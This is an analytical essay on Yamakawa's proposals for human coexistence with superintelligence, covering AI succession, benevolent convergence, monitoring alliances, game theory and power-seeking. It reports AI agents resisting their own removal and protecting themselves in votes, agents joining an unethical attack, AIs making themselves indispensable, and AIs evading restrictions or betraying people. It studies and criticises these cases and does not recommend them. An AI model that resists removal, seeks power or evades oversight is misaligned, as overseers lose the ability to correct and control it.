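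Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that natural selection will favor selfish AIs. Natural selection requires individuals that differ, traits that pass to later generations, and differences in how successfully individuals spread. He thought AIs would meet all three conditions. Companies and armies under pressure from rivals will tend to adopt AIs that break rules when they can get away with it, because these AIs have more options than those that never do. Because AI generations can be very short, he expected AIs to evolve far faster than animals. He thought this would be bad for the AIs too, since arms races waste resources and could leave them in perpetual conflict.

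The digital society that Yamakawa describes would also meet these conditions, because it would deliberately build varied individuals, store their designs and activate some more often than others. This need not be dangerous if the society, like a dog breeder, chooses the most cooperative individuals for the next generation. But if individuals are activated on demand, the ones that run most are those that others believe they need. An individual could get more running time by making itself seem indispensable, for example by leaving a machine in a state that only it could repair.

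Simulated markets and games suggest that a digital society's rules would strongly affect how long it lasts. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for games in which selfish choices harm the group. Some strategies were meant to serve the group and others the player. The researchers simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever type earned more. When the games had 64 players, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone did poorly. The players were anonymous and could not negotiate or punish anyone. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, by contrast, selection made agents more cooperative once they had a mediator or binding contracts. So a digital society would need effective institutions before selfish strategies spread.

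### Contentment and sleep

Yamakawa expected digital life forms to use resources sparingly because they could plan for the whole society. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents manage a shared supply without such planning. Four copies of the same model drew electricity from a common reserve that renewed itself, and each was told to keep its own supply running. They preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its fastest rate of renewal. When demand was 20% higher, all three families of models drew too much, and by rounds 5 to 7 the reserve had fallen below the level at which it renewed fastest.

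The agents could have avoided this by reducing their demand. The researchers calculated that even purely selfish agents would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds, so the failure came from short-sightedness as well as greed, even though the agents were instructed to keep operating. They couldn't communicate or make rules, so the experiment doesn't test Yamakawa's goal management system. It does show that such a system would have to provide most of the restraint, because digital agents aren't automatically content with less.

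Dormancy is a more original part of the proposal, and the closest test of it is Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026). Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish a round. Some groups could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, 75% of these groups finished without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups that couldn't make laws, but the difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. In a harsher version, where the lake's sustainable yield was 28 fish a round, enough for only four agents, one group in 40 finished without starvation.

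The agents identified what was wrong and often proposed laws to remove a member, but only 1.6% of these proposals passed when a preview named the agent that would be removed. In a separate test with one fixed law, 8% of votes favoured it when the preview named an agent that would be removed immediately, compared with 55% when the removal would happen in a later crisis. Agents also protected themselves. One model voted for a removal law it had proposed 85% of the time when the law turned out to affect another agent, but 3% of the time when it affected the model itself.

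The five agents could solve this problem by taking turns to sleep, one in each round. The other four would need exactly 28 fish, and nobody would have to leave for good. Rehm's fixed removal law removed agents permanently, so its unpopularity doesn't show that agents would reject taking turns to sleep. But an agent with unfinished work might still resist a long sleep, as the 2019 agents might resist storage. In Rehm's tests, a note saying that the removed agent would leave unharmed made little difference to the vote, which suggests that reversibility alone may not be enough.

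Training or instructions might help more. A single sentence of framing raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to as much as 91%, and reminders of their duty to the community also raised it considerably. A designer could use this to create agents that willingly go to sleep, but an attacker could just as easily use it to keep them awake or persuade the useful ones to leave.

Groups also did better when they started with 100 units in a common treasury. Eleven of 40 such groups finished without starvation, and ten of those kept all five members. A digital society might therefore rely less on sacrifice if it saved resources in good times, but saving requires the restraint that the agents at the energy reserve lacked.

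### When everyone has the same design

Digital life forms would share their design data across the whole society, so one useful invention could benefit everyone, but a hidden flaw would spread the same way. Irish farmers in the 1840s depended heavily on one variety of potato, and a single disease destroyed much of the crop several years in a row. Species that can't exchange genes improve more slowly, but the same infection rarely kills all of them.

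Yamakawa's society would contain many kinds of individual, which reduces the danger of a shared flaw if the differences go deep enough. Robots with different bodies could still share the same operating system or the same mistaken belief about their common goal. To be safe, the society would have to maintain several independent designs and avoid spreading every improvement to all of them at once. It would then lose some of the efficiency gained by sharing, and the independent designs might begin to compete.

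A digital society might still last despite these objections, but its stability would depend on control of copying, honest monitoring and a deliberate variety of designs. People could adopt some of its measures without becoming digital or giving up power. For example, they can store information cheaply, use computers to coordinate and agree to limit weapons. A digital society might do these things better, but the diagram doesn't show by how much.

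### Should people retire?

In the part of the preprint that Yamakawa left out in 2024, he and Matsuo asked people to see digital life forms as successors and raise them with "parental love". They pointed out that people had gradually widened the circle of those they protect, from family to nation to humanity, and might widen it again to include digital life. They also quoted a saying from the *Shiji*, an ancient Chinese history, that those who have succeeded should leave when their work is done.

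They proposed a gradual handover, using scenarios from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. At first, people and digital life forms would live side by side, with property rights protecting everyone. As the digital society became much more capable, it would look after people discreetly, so that they still felt in charge of their lives. Finally, digital descendants would replace humanity. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, these scenarios ranked second, third and fifth in popularity. The favourite was an egalitarian world in which nobody had a reason to create superintelligence, but the authors considered it unrealistic because of the race to develop AI.

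The final stage is hard to reconcile with the promise to support human society. The authors admitted that humanity would then continue only through human-like patterns in the digital society, not through people with living bodies, and that they hadn't dispelled the discomfort this might cause. They hoped that digital minds modelled on people would speak for humanity before then, but they didn't know whether such minds would be ready in time or how they could remain valuable to the digital society. They also hadn't identified the technology for a self-sustaining digital society or fully worked out a path to a stable one.

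The early stage has a problem too, because property rights may not protect people for long. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they need human workers, taxpayers and customers. That need supports the influence people have through votes and purchases. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AIs do the work, most people lose their wages and the power to strike, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

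Kulveit and colleagues described a milder outcome, in which people remain rich but lose their influence, and a worse one, in which AIs legally outbid them for land, energy and materials until they can't afford to live. Neither outcome requires a hostile AI or a sudden takeover, and Kulveit and colleagues thought that making each AI system follow its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent them. They were writing about an unplanned loss of power. A planned handover could include guarantees, such as land reserved for people, but people could no longer enforce them. Yamakawa and Matsuo themselves wrote that the digital society might not keep its original friendly values.

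Their hope for worthy successors depends on those values too. After Yamakawa posted the 2024 paper on LessWrong, a reader replied that digital heirs should have fully human minds and emotions, and warned that economic competition could make them sacrifice their values for efficiency. People would then have made way for successors that existed only briefly. Hendrycks more generally rejected the idea that AIs are humanity's rightful heirs, arguing that evolution doesn't necessarily lead to anything good.

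*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the case against ceding power, pointing out that the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh both assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while AIs still needed people, gradual disempowerment would be much less likely to become complete. But a digital society couldn't take over in that case either, so this criticism doesn't help the argument for a life revolution.

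Yamakawa and Matsuo's best reply is that people should compare the handover with the future they would otherwise have, which may not be one of safe human rule. They granted that a life revolution may not be the best outcome for humanity, but called it the "next best option" if people are likely to exhaust their resources, fail to stop fighting or lose their position to AI anyway. Their closing call for people to promote the life revolution actively went beyond this conditional argument.

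Even if human rule is dangerous, it could be wise to delay a handover. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people face a 1% risk of catastrophe each year and that a handover today would have a 40% chance of ending in disaster and a 60% chance of success. If people wait ten years and research reduces the risk of the handover to 20%, they have about a 90% chance of surviving the wait and then an 80% chance of success, or about 72% overall. In this example, waiting ten years is better as long as research reduces the risk of the handover to below about 34%.

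A possible answer is that the time left may be short, and an AI might take power before the ten years are over. In the same example, a yearly risk of 5% would give waiting about a 48% chance of success, making it the worse choice. But people who wait can still hand over power later, and they probably can't take it back once they do.

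## Would a superintelligence have reasons to treat people well?

If people give up power to a superintelligence or lose it to one, their future will depend on how the superintelligence wants to treat them. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) describes a talk in which Joshua Fox distinguished instrumental from axiomatic benevolence. An agent is instrumentally benevolent if it treats others well because they can monitor, punish and reward it. It is axiomatically benevolent if their welfare is one of its own goals. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because he fears complaints is instrumentally benevolent, while one who runs after a customer with a forgotten wallet is probably axiomatically benevolent. Fox argued that superintelligence guarantees neither kind of benevolence, and that people might be unable to monitor, punish or reward a superintelligence.

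Yamakawa at first hoped for something close to axiomatic benevolence, which would protect people even if they had no power. He and his colleagues later asked how benevolence might develop from the way AIs and people interact.

### Universal altruism

Yamakawa (2024), in *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism*, described universal altruism as an ethical outlook that values every sentient being, whether or not it is useful to the superintelligence. That last condition matters most, because people may well become useless to it. He considered two ways a superintelligence might acquire this outlook. It might need altruism to survive in a society, or it might arrive at altruism by exploring values on its own. He concluded that universal altruism was "a realistic and promising prospect".

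The argument from survival has the same gap as the ecosystem scenario. It gives a superintelligence a reason to be good to the peers it needs, but universal altruism also covers beings whose help the superintelligence doesn't need.

The argument from exploration assumes that a mind will become altruistic if it thinks about values for long enough. But people who have thought hard about how to live have reached different conclusions, becoming humanitarians, nationalists and hermits, whereas mathematicians who work alone find the same prime numbers. Even if there are moral truths to discover, a superintelligence could learn that suffering is bad and still not care about preventing it.

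Later in 2024, in *Strategic Approaches to Guiding Superintelligence Ethics*, Yamakawa and Hayashi proposed "superintelligent ethics induction", an attempt to make a superintelligence more likely to become altruistic after it had left human control. They hoped it would form these values itself, because they thought current alignment methods, which impose human intentions and values, have limits. They wanted to study this with socio-economic simulations, among other methods.

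Universal altruism might also endanger people. People kill tens of billions of land animals a year for food, and a superintelligence that cared about every sentient being would presumably object. It might only stop people from eating meat, or it might change them or let them die out. Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, wrote that it was unclear how a benevolent superintelligence could want "omnivorous killer apes" like present-day humans to walk the Earth. Yamakawa's own 2023 flowchart includes a superintelligence that leads humanity to a gentle extinction to reduce suffering. To be safe, people need a superintelligence that values their continued existence as well as the reduction of pain.

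### Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

The best-known argument against expecting benevolence is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that, with some caveats, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. A superintelligence's final goal might therefore be to count grains of sand. It would understand human morality better than any philosopher and could use that knowledge to predict people, but it would have no reason to act morally.

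Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. It rules out only the idea that intelligence by itself makes a mind benevolent, so a benevolent superintelligence is still possible. This is compatible with the position of Yamakawa, who accepted that a superintelligence might not have universal altruism by nature and took this as a reason to encourage it.

Some writers think this idea is closer to the truth than Bostrom allows. Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) introduces work by the futurist John Smart and the philosopher Clément Vidal suggesting that ethics and empathy may develop naturally in networked intelligence. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a forum post, accepts orthogonality as a logical possibility but calls it "almost certainly wrong" as a prediction about superintelligence descended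 from language models. The post argues that such a system would carry the deep structure of human values because it would have developed from human writing.

The argument about language models is more useful because it concerns systems that exist. Training on human writing does make some goals more likely than others, and an obsession with sand is probably not one of the likely ones. But human writing contains cruelty and conquest as well as kindness, and developers then train the models further for other purposes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 often recognised that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway, so learning human moral ideas did not ensure that they acted on them.

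In his series *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Kobayashi, a Japanese economist outside Yamakawa's group, argues that a society's ideals must rest on the principle that everything is fallible. He applies this to ordinary people and to people whom AI has made superhuman. A superintelligence that took its own fallibility seriously would have a reason not to exterminate people, because if doing so turned out to be a mistake, it could never undo it. This reason doesn't require sympathy for people, but it does require a superintelligence that still cares about being wrong, and one that only wanted to count sand would care only about mistakes in its count.

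### The Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis

In 2025 Yamakawa made the more guarded claim that some advanced AIs may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions. He called this the Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis. In an English version of the paper posted that February, *Proposing Human Survival Strategy based on the NAIA Vision*, he wrote that the hypothesis was "not proven" and was one of several possible scenarios.

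He named the conditions for convergence only in general terms, as the AI's environment, initial design and algorithms, and left it to later research to find out which ones would work. Nobody can test the hypothesis until that research is done, because if an AI turned out to be malevolent, a defender could always answer that the conditions had not been right.

The hypothesis is a working assumption rather than a prediction. Yamakawa reasoned that human efforts would be futile if benevolent convergence were impossible but could greatly change the outcome if it were possible, so people should act on the assumption that it is possible.

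This wager is a reason to put some effort into coexistence, but whether that is the best use of effort depends on how likely the hypothesis is, and Yamakawa gave no probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, and that work on coexistence raises humanity's chance of survival by 30 percentage points if it is true and by nothing if it is false. The work then adds 3 points on average. That is much better than nothing, but work on control would be a better use of the same people and money if it added 5 points.

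His premise is also too strong. Even if no AI ever became benevolent, people might survive by not building a superintelligence, or by keeping control of one or having something it needed. If every AI were certain to become benevolent, people would only have to survive until then. The wager matters most if the outcome is uncertain and people can influence it.

Yamakawa was particularly worried about the time before convergence, when AIs would depend on people less and less and so have a weaker selfish reason to keep them safe. If AIs could run their own factories by 2040, for example, but didn't become benevolent until 2050, people would have to survive for ten years with neither the AIs' dependence nor their benevolence to protect them. He therefore wanted to speed up convergence and to prevent extinction in the meantime. He called an AI's concern about its own failure "anxiety" and a turn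 against humanity "betrayal", but he meant strategic calculations, not feelings.

### The Necessary Alliance

Yamakawa proposed research on machine ethics, a balance between alignment and monitoring, and diplomacy to keep human societies stable. He also proposed a new organisation, the Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement, as a permanent point of contact between humanity and advanced AIs. The AIs should find it more trustworthy than any other human organisation. A council would make the decisions and working groups would carry them out, with selected AIs as special advisers.

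The organisation would have two main tools. The Dynamic Adaptive Risk Gate would widen or narrow an AI's permissions according to continuous audits, and could include kill switches. The Integrated Betrayal Risk Framework would estimate how likely AIs were to turn on people, given their autonomy, the quality of monitoring and the stability of society. Yamakawa thought that publishing these estimates could also discourage war, because voters and leaders would have another reason to avoid a major conflict if they believed it might lead AIs to abandon humanity. He expected ordinary diplomacy to remain the main way of preventing wars.

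Companies that accepted the alliance's audits would gain access to the markets of participating countries, and countries that develop AI could hope to make their technology an international standard. Yamakawa wanted to begin with small pilot projects, then move to international agreements and eventually give advanced AIs a part in decisions. He described the plan as mainly conceptual. He hadn't settled what data the risk estimates would use, or how the organisation would stay independent of governments and companies.

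The hardest part would be deciding how tightly to restrict the AIs. Yamakawa argued that heavy restrictions give an AI a reason to escape them, while weak ones allow rogue AIs to multiply. As a compromise, he proposed keeping a few basic prohibitions, such as a ban on large-scale harm, and letting AIs develop the rest of their ethics freely. This would avoid needless friction with AIs that mostly behave well. But the AIs people most need to stop, those that want to do large-scale harm, would still have reason to evade the ban.

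Trust raises a similar difficulty. AIs could reasonably trust an auditor that was strict but fair, as an honest company might, but they could also prefer one that was easy to fool. The alliance would have to make sure it hadn't won their trust by inspecting them badly.

### Emergent Machine Ethics

Yamakawa's February 2025 paper included a plan for AIs to generate and refine their own ethical standards, even without relying on human-centred values. He called this Self-Evolving Machine Ethics in the Japanese society's version. In December, Yamakawa and colleagues published a full framework, called Emergent Machine Ethics, that gave people a larger role.

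The four authors want to encourage what they call co-creative ethics, norms that promote coexistence and that AIs, people and hybrids of the two form by themselves through interaction. This definition includes the result they want, so if AIs developed stable norms that ignore people, as they might well do, those norms would not count as co-creative. The authors think humanity's long-term survival depends on whether superintelligence develops co-creative ethics in particular.

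They divided the research into three pillars.

| Pillar | What it would take in | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics Emergence Dynamics | Game theory, simulations of many learning agents, and limits on computing power and communication | The conditions under which co-creative ethics emerges and lasts |
| Inter-Intelligence Evaluation System | Judgments by AIs, people and hybrids of one another's conduct | Reliable warnings of unethical conduct, and responses to it |
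| Human Co-creation Groundwork | Human values, examples of good behaviour and the reasons behind them | Starting values for AIs and, later, advice from AIs on human ethics |

Researchers in Ethics Emergence Dynamics would study when interaction leads to co-creative ethics and when it leads to something worse. They would treat limits as potentially helpful. For example, agents with too little computing power to do everything alone may have more reason to cooperate. The work is meant to be descriptive, so researchers could also find that the hoped-for ethics is unstable.

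One branch compares biological life with AI. According to the organisers' *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics*, it examines how beings under different physical constraints come to regulate their behaviour differently, some by protecting individuals and others by doing what is best for the collective. The findings could be unfavourable to people. At a SIG-AGI panel discussion in August 2025, Endo raised a well-known moral dilemma in which a man can't afford the medicine his dying wife needs, so he steals it. Yamakawa pointed out that if the wife were an AI, she might simply be stopped and restarted later. Beings that can pause and copy themselves have little need for a rule that every individual life is precious, so they may never develop one. Yamakawa also thought that AI groups might protect their society while giving little weight to individuals, the opposite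 of "leaving no one behind".

The Inter-Intelligence Evaluation System would replace a central inspector with many evaluators. Suppose someone asks an AI to write malicious software. The AI should refuse, and if it doesn't, other AIs and people should notice and report it. The system would then combine their reports, check how reliable each evaluator is and decide on a response. The proposal describes refusing such requests as an important application. As with the arbiters on Yamakawa's imaginary planet, much depends on whether the evaluators are honest and willing to act against other AIs. Their agreement will not help if most of them are AIs that are indifferent to people.

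People would contribute most at the start, through Human Co-creation Groundwork. They would give AIs good starting values, with reasons, and then let them develop further. To do this they would use existing methods such as imitation learning, in which an AI copies examples of behaviour, and inverse reinforcement learning, in which it infers people's goals from their behaviour. Eventually AIs would also point out inconsistencies in human ethics. The authors also suggested that the way people treat today's AIs may affect how a superintelligence regards humanity.

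Naoto Iwahashi, a researcher at Okayama Prefectural University, argued at the August panel that letting AIs create their own motivations was very risky and that people should design those motivations carefully. Yamakawa replied that motivations such as avoiding catastrophe might arise anyway through instrumental convergence. That may be true, but it only shows that designers can't foresee every sub-goal. They might still do better to set the most important goals themselves.

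Yamakawa and his co-authors wrote that they hope for convergence to co-creative ethics but do not consider it inevitable, that their framework is still theoretical, and that large-scale experiments are still to come. They also admitted that it is unclear how much more powerful than humanity a superintelligence will be, and whether real cooperation would be possible given that gap.

### When cooperation can defend itself

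To find out when co-creative ethics would last, the authors turned to a concept that the biologist John Maynard Smith helped develop. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone in a population uses it, a small group using any other strategy does worse and so dies out. Write E(A, B) for the payoff to a player using strategy A against one using B. Strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy T, either

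E(S, S) > E(T, S),

or E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T).

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this could protect cooperation. The following example is an illustration and doesn't come from the paper. In each round two players cooperate or defect, and each receives these points:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

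After each round there is a probability w that the same two players meet again. A conditional cooperator begins by cooperating and then copies whatever its partner did last. Two conditional cooperators get 3 points in every round, which adds up to

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w).

A constant defector who meets a conditional cooperator gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, or

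5 + w / (1 − w).

Conditional cooperation does better if 3 / (1 − w) > 5 + w / (1 − w). Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives 3 > 5 − 4w, so w must be greater than 1/2. If w is 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14. If w is 0.25, cooperation is worth 4 points and defection about 5.3, so the defectors spread.

This is weaker than full evolutionary stability. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating can beat conditional cooperators unless w is above 2/3. When there are no defectors, players who always cooperate do exactly as well as conditional cooperators, so they can slowly become common. Defectors can then exploit them.

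Constant defection is also stable against a single conditional cooperator, who loses a point in the first round and never makes it up. But if w is 0.9 and players meet at random, conditional cooperators do better on average once they make up more than one in 17 of the population. This is a good argument for Human Co-creation Groundwork, because a fairly small group of well-prepared AIs at the start could determine whether a whole society cooperates.

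### When one side can't punish

The calculation assumes that both players can hurt each other. Suppose that one player is a superintelligence and the other is humanity, and that people can no longer withhold anything it wants. If it exploits them, it gets 5 points in every round, because they can't retaliate. If it cooperates, it gets 3. Over time, exploitation is worth 5 / (1 − w) and cooperation 3 / (1 − w), so exploitation is better however likely the two are to meet again. When w is 0.9, exploitation is worth 50 points and cooperation 30.

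The prospect of future meetings protected the conditional cooperator only because the cooperator could retaliate against a defector when they met again. The central difficulty for people who face a far stronger party is that they may be unable to retaliate.

People don't need equal power, though. Suppose that after a betrayal they can reduce the superintelligence's gain to x points a round. Cooperation is then better for it if

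w > 2 / (5 − x).

If x is 1, the threshold is 1/2, as before. If x is 2, w must be above 2/3. Once x reaches 3, no value of w is high enough, because continued exploitation yields at least as much as cooperation. People are protected only while they can make exploitation worth less than cooperation. They probably can today, because AIs still depend on them, but x rises as that dependence shrinks.

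Other AIs might punish a superintelligence for betraying people. If it lost their trust, it would gain less later, even though people were helpless against it. This is the best hope for protecting people through a superintelligence's self-interest alone, but the other AIs would need a reason to punish it. They might see cruelty to people as a warning of how it would treat anyone weaker than itself, or they might instead take a share of what it gained from the betrayal.

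People might also offer something that a superintelligence couldn't easily replace. At the August panel, Yamakawa suggested diversity, which he had already recommended in his 2017 interview as protection against an unpredictable future. He thought a sufficiently intelligent AI should see the value of diversity too, but added that it was unclear how far an AI would take this. It might keep the benefits of human diversity with a few thousand people in a reserve, or with good records and stored DNA. When a reader of *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* objected that coexistence would require solving alignment or control first, a defender of the manifesto conceded that humanity could offer only limited value to an all-powerful superintelligence.

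Axiomatic benevolence would solve the problem, and a little might be enough. In the one-sided game, the superintelligence cooperates if it values people's welfare at more than 2 points a round, the amount it gives up by not exploiting them. If it controls the resources of a solar system, it may give up very little by sparing the Earth. Economists study a similar situation in the dictator game, in which one person divides some money and the other must accept the result. Many people give something away, even to strangers. But their ancestors lived among rough equals who could retaliate and gossip, and an AI might have no such history. Even a small act of generosity might also put a superintelligence at a disadvantage if it has powerful rivals.

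### What researchers have tried

Experiments with language-model agents have so far tested cooperation mostly between players of equal power. In the games of Tewolde and colleagues, both players could hurt each other by defecting, and repeated play made the models much more cooperative. That result fits the calculation for equals but doesn't test the one-sided case. Researchers could test that case fairly easily by taking away one player's power to retaliate and seeing whether the models still cooperated with it.

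Endo works on the values of the models themselves. He uses theories of how adults mature to judge a language model's stage of moral development, then tries to raise it by having the model reflect on its experience of dilemmas. His target is a stage that emphasises diversity and wholeness, because he hopes an AI at that stage would want people to continue to exist. In August 2025 he reported that the model had not yet reached it. Even if the model does, it may only have learned to discuss dilemmas well.

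Yamakawa and colleagues report that the same problem came up at the machine ethics workshop in Singapore in January 2026, where participants discussed after-the-fact rationalisation in human moral judgment and in the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. If a model's stated reasons did not cause its decision, good reasons are weak evidence that the model has good values.

In *Invited Talk at AAAI’26 Workshop on Machine Ethics*, Tennant (2026), a doctoral researcher at University College London, asked whether learning is enough to make machines moral or only teaches them to imitate moral behaviour. She placed systems on a scale from those that infer ethics from data to those that follow strict formal logic, and argued for combining the two approaches. Formal definitions of moral conduct can serve as goals for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards,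 so that the agent adopts the goals rather than merely obeying rules. Her research includes intrinsic moral rewards, which an agent receives for acting morally, whatever else it gains.

The one-sided game has no such reward. If one worth more than 2 points a round is added, the agent cooperates with a player who can't punish it. But the designers supply the reward, so this is closer to alignment than to ethics that emerges without them. A superintelligence able to rewrite itself might also remove the reward, though one that truly valued people would have a reason not to.

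### Do general agents seek power?

ALIGN's most mathematical work on the motives of very capable agents is not reassuring. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025), by two of the group's members, compares AIXI with Self-AIXI. AIXI is an idealised agent that no real computer could run. It considers every computable world it might be in, updates its beliefs as evidence arrives and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Self-AIXI learns by predicting its own behaviour, so it doesn't have to search every possible plan.

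They related these agents to empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. An agent in a room with eight doors, each leading to a different place, has 3 bits of empowerment, because it can bring about eight distinguishable futures and 2³ is 8. If all eight doors lead to the same corridor, it has none.

Their main equation can be written as

variational empowerment = I − D,

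where I is the information that the agent's actions carry about the future, and D measures how far its current behaviour is from the best possible behaviour. As Self-AIXI learns, D shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi concluded that an agent which improves itself in this way also maximises its empowerment. Most earlier authors had explained power-seeking as a means to future reward. In this account it can also come from curiosity and a wish to keep options open, so even an AI scientist that only wanted to find the truth might seek control over its surroundings.

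The conclusion seems to go further than the equation, which shows that learning closes the gap between variational empowerment and I, but not that the agent will look for situations in which it has more power. When D reaches zero, the two quantities are equal, but I may be small. In a world that gives its highest reward to an agent that locks itself in a cell, a perfect learner would lock itself in. D would be zero, and the agent would have almost no power. An agent probably would seek more power in many ordinary worlds, where options are useful, but that is the familiar argument from instrumental convergence. Hayashi and Takahashi ran no experiments and acknowledged that their results assume unlimited computing power and a true world that is among those the agent considers.

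If they are right about curiosity, good intentions offer less protection than Yamakawa's hypothesis requires. A curious agent might restrain people who could switch it off, because they threaten its options. It might also hesitate to destroy people, because human extinction would permanently close off options. Its choice would depend on how much it expected to learn or gain from people.

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the leading arguments that very different agents would converge on seeking power. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter accept that agents like AIXI would seek power, including power over people, to control their own rewards. But they also designed a variant meant not to seek such power, so how strongly an agent seeks power may depend on its design as well as its intelligence.

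## What could people do if control is lost?

People can't count on a superintelligence to want them alive, so Yamakawa also looked for what they could do for themselves. His June 2024 programme, Post-Singularity Symbiosis, is based on the premise that people will be unable to control a superintelligence as they wish. He divided the research into three areas: analysing superintelligence, guiding it so that it treats people well, and strengthening people so that they can live beside it. He listed 16 topics, which he called tentative. Some only restate a hope, such as that superintelligence will become altruistic, but others describe work that someone could start now.

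The most useful of the analysis topics is what people are worth to a superintelligence. Yamakawa wanted researchers to estimate when AIs would stop needing people. As things people could offer, he mentioned labour, a culture that AIs could consult when they form their own ethics, and records of human skill, such as the games of Go from which the program AlphaGo first learned. The Go example is discouraging because AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and beat an earlier version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. People also can't withhold their records once an AI has a copy. Labour is a better offer because people have to keep supplying it.

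Yamakawa also wanted to know what could make a society of AIs unstable. In a crisis, people often assume that life will go on as usual, which is called normality bias. He thought a superintelligence might lack this bias and so be too averse to risk. If he is right, a superintelligence that isn't hostile to people could still endanger them, because it might act to remove even a very small threat.

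People have to communicate with a superintelligence to guide it. Yamakawa proposed an intermediary, an AGI modelled on the human brain that would think much as people do but at close to a superintelligence's speed. According to the Japanese abstract in which he objected to treating superintelligence as a mere tool, the intermediary would help superintelligences understand human behaviour and would explain their debates to people. It would also preserve human culture and argue for human welfare in the superintelligences' society. He hoped this would allow a "mutual alignment", in which people and superintelligences respect each other's sovereignty and adjust to each other.

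Engineers could compare the intermediary's computations with activity in the brain, which would give them some chance of recognising pain or empathy in it. But however well they understood the intermediary, they couldn't check its translations if they were unable to follow the superintelligence's own reasoning. Yamakawa planned to publish the design early so that people could convert the first AGI into a brain-like one, whoever had built it. But a company that had just won the race to AGI would have little reason to agree to the conversion.

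His ideas for strengthening people include settlements in space and a decentralised society that can withstand the failure of a superintelligence. He conceded that settlements would be difficult in the short term and might not help against a superintelligence that wanted to harm people. Decentralisation is more practical. For example, a city whose water pumps can be worked by hand can survive losing the AI that normally runs them, whether that AI has broken down, rebelled or lost interest.

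### Threats and bluffs

A few items on the list are closer to deterrence than to symbiosis. Besides the bluff about kill switches, Yamakawa suggested that people might stage simulated attacks on the superintelligence or develop switches to launch a worldwide electromagnetic pulse attack, which could destroy electronics. He presented all of these as ways to make the superintelligence more robust, though they could destroy its trust in people.

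The simulated attacks could be harmless if the superintelligence agreed to them, just as companies hire hackers to test their defences. A real pulse weapon is more dangerous. It would also disable hospitals and water supplies, so a superintelligence might doubt that people would use it. If it believed they would, it would have a reason to disarm them first.

A bluff has little downside while it works, but if the superintelligence sees through it, people lose its trust and reveal their weakness. This bluff was also weakened from the start because Yamakawa described it under his own name on a public forum where a future AI could read it.

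### The ten survival principles

Yamakawa drafted ten principles for human survival as a starting point for more specific advice. About half of them guide action, meaning that they would change a decision people might otherwise make. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from Yamakawa.

| Principle | Guides action? | Example or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and adapt to AI | Yes | Study an AI's motives before relying on it |
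| Pursue unique human values | Partly | People must first find abilities that AIs lack |
| Build a decentralised society | Yes | Don't run every hospital and power station on one AI |
| Protect dignity and rights | No | Someone would have to enforce them |
| Strengthen adaptability and resilience | Yes | Keep manual controls and stocks of food |
| Pass on education and culture | Yes | Keep teaching skills that machines already do better |
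| Live in symbiosis with AI | No | An AI may not want to |
| Take a long-term perspective | No | People still have to decide what to give up now |
| Respect diversity | No | Ways of life can conflict |
| Behave ethically | No | People disagree about what counts as misuse of AI |

Yamakawa gave creativity, empathy and ethical judgment as examples of unique human values. Language models already imitate all three fairly well, and even a unique ability would protect people only if it served an AI's goals.

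Another difficulty is that most of the practical principles have to be carried out before control is lost. For example, people can no longer decide to use several AIs to run power stations once a single AI runs them all. Yamakawa wrote that people should protect their rights, culture and diversity "even under the control of AI", but an AI with that much control could forbid it.

### How long will AIs need people?

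Human labour would give people a strong bargaining position for as long as AIs needed it. Yamakawa (2024) tried to estimate how long that would be in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*. AIs can copy their software easily, but they run on computers, and somebody has to make the chips, supply the electricity and repair the machines. With help from ChatGPT, he listed 21 technologies that AIs would need to survive without people, including self-repair, self-replication, energy supply, raw material acquisition, learning and ethical judgment.

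He then asked language models to rate the difficulty of each technology from 1 to 5, in half steps. Level 1 meant the problem would take a few months to several years to solve, level 3 a few decades, and level 5 possibly more than a century. The models gave separate ratings for AIs with people helping on site, AIs with remote human help, AIs alone on Earth and AIs alone in space. For space, they had to assume that the basic problems of building there were already solved.

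Yamakawa ran this exercise five times, three times with versions of ChatGPT and twice with Google's Gemini. Four of the runs broadly agreed:

| Human support | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Full | Several decades |
| Remote | Just under a century for many technologies |
| None, on Earth | Several decades to more than a century, depending on the run and the technology |
| None, in space | More than a century |

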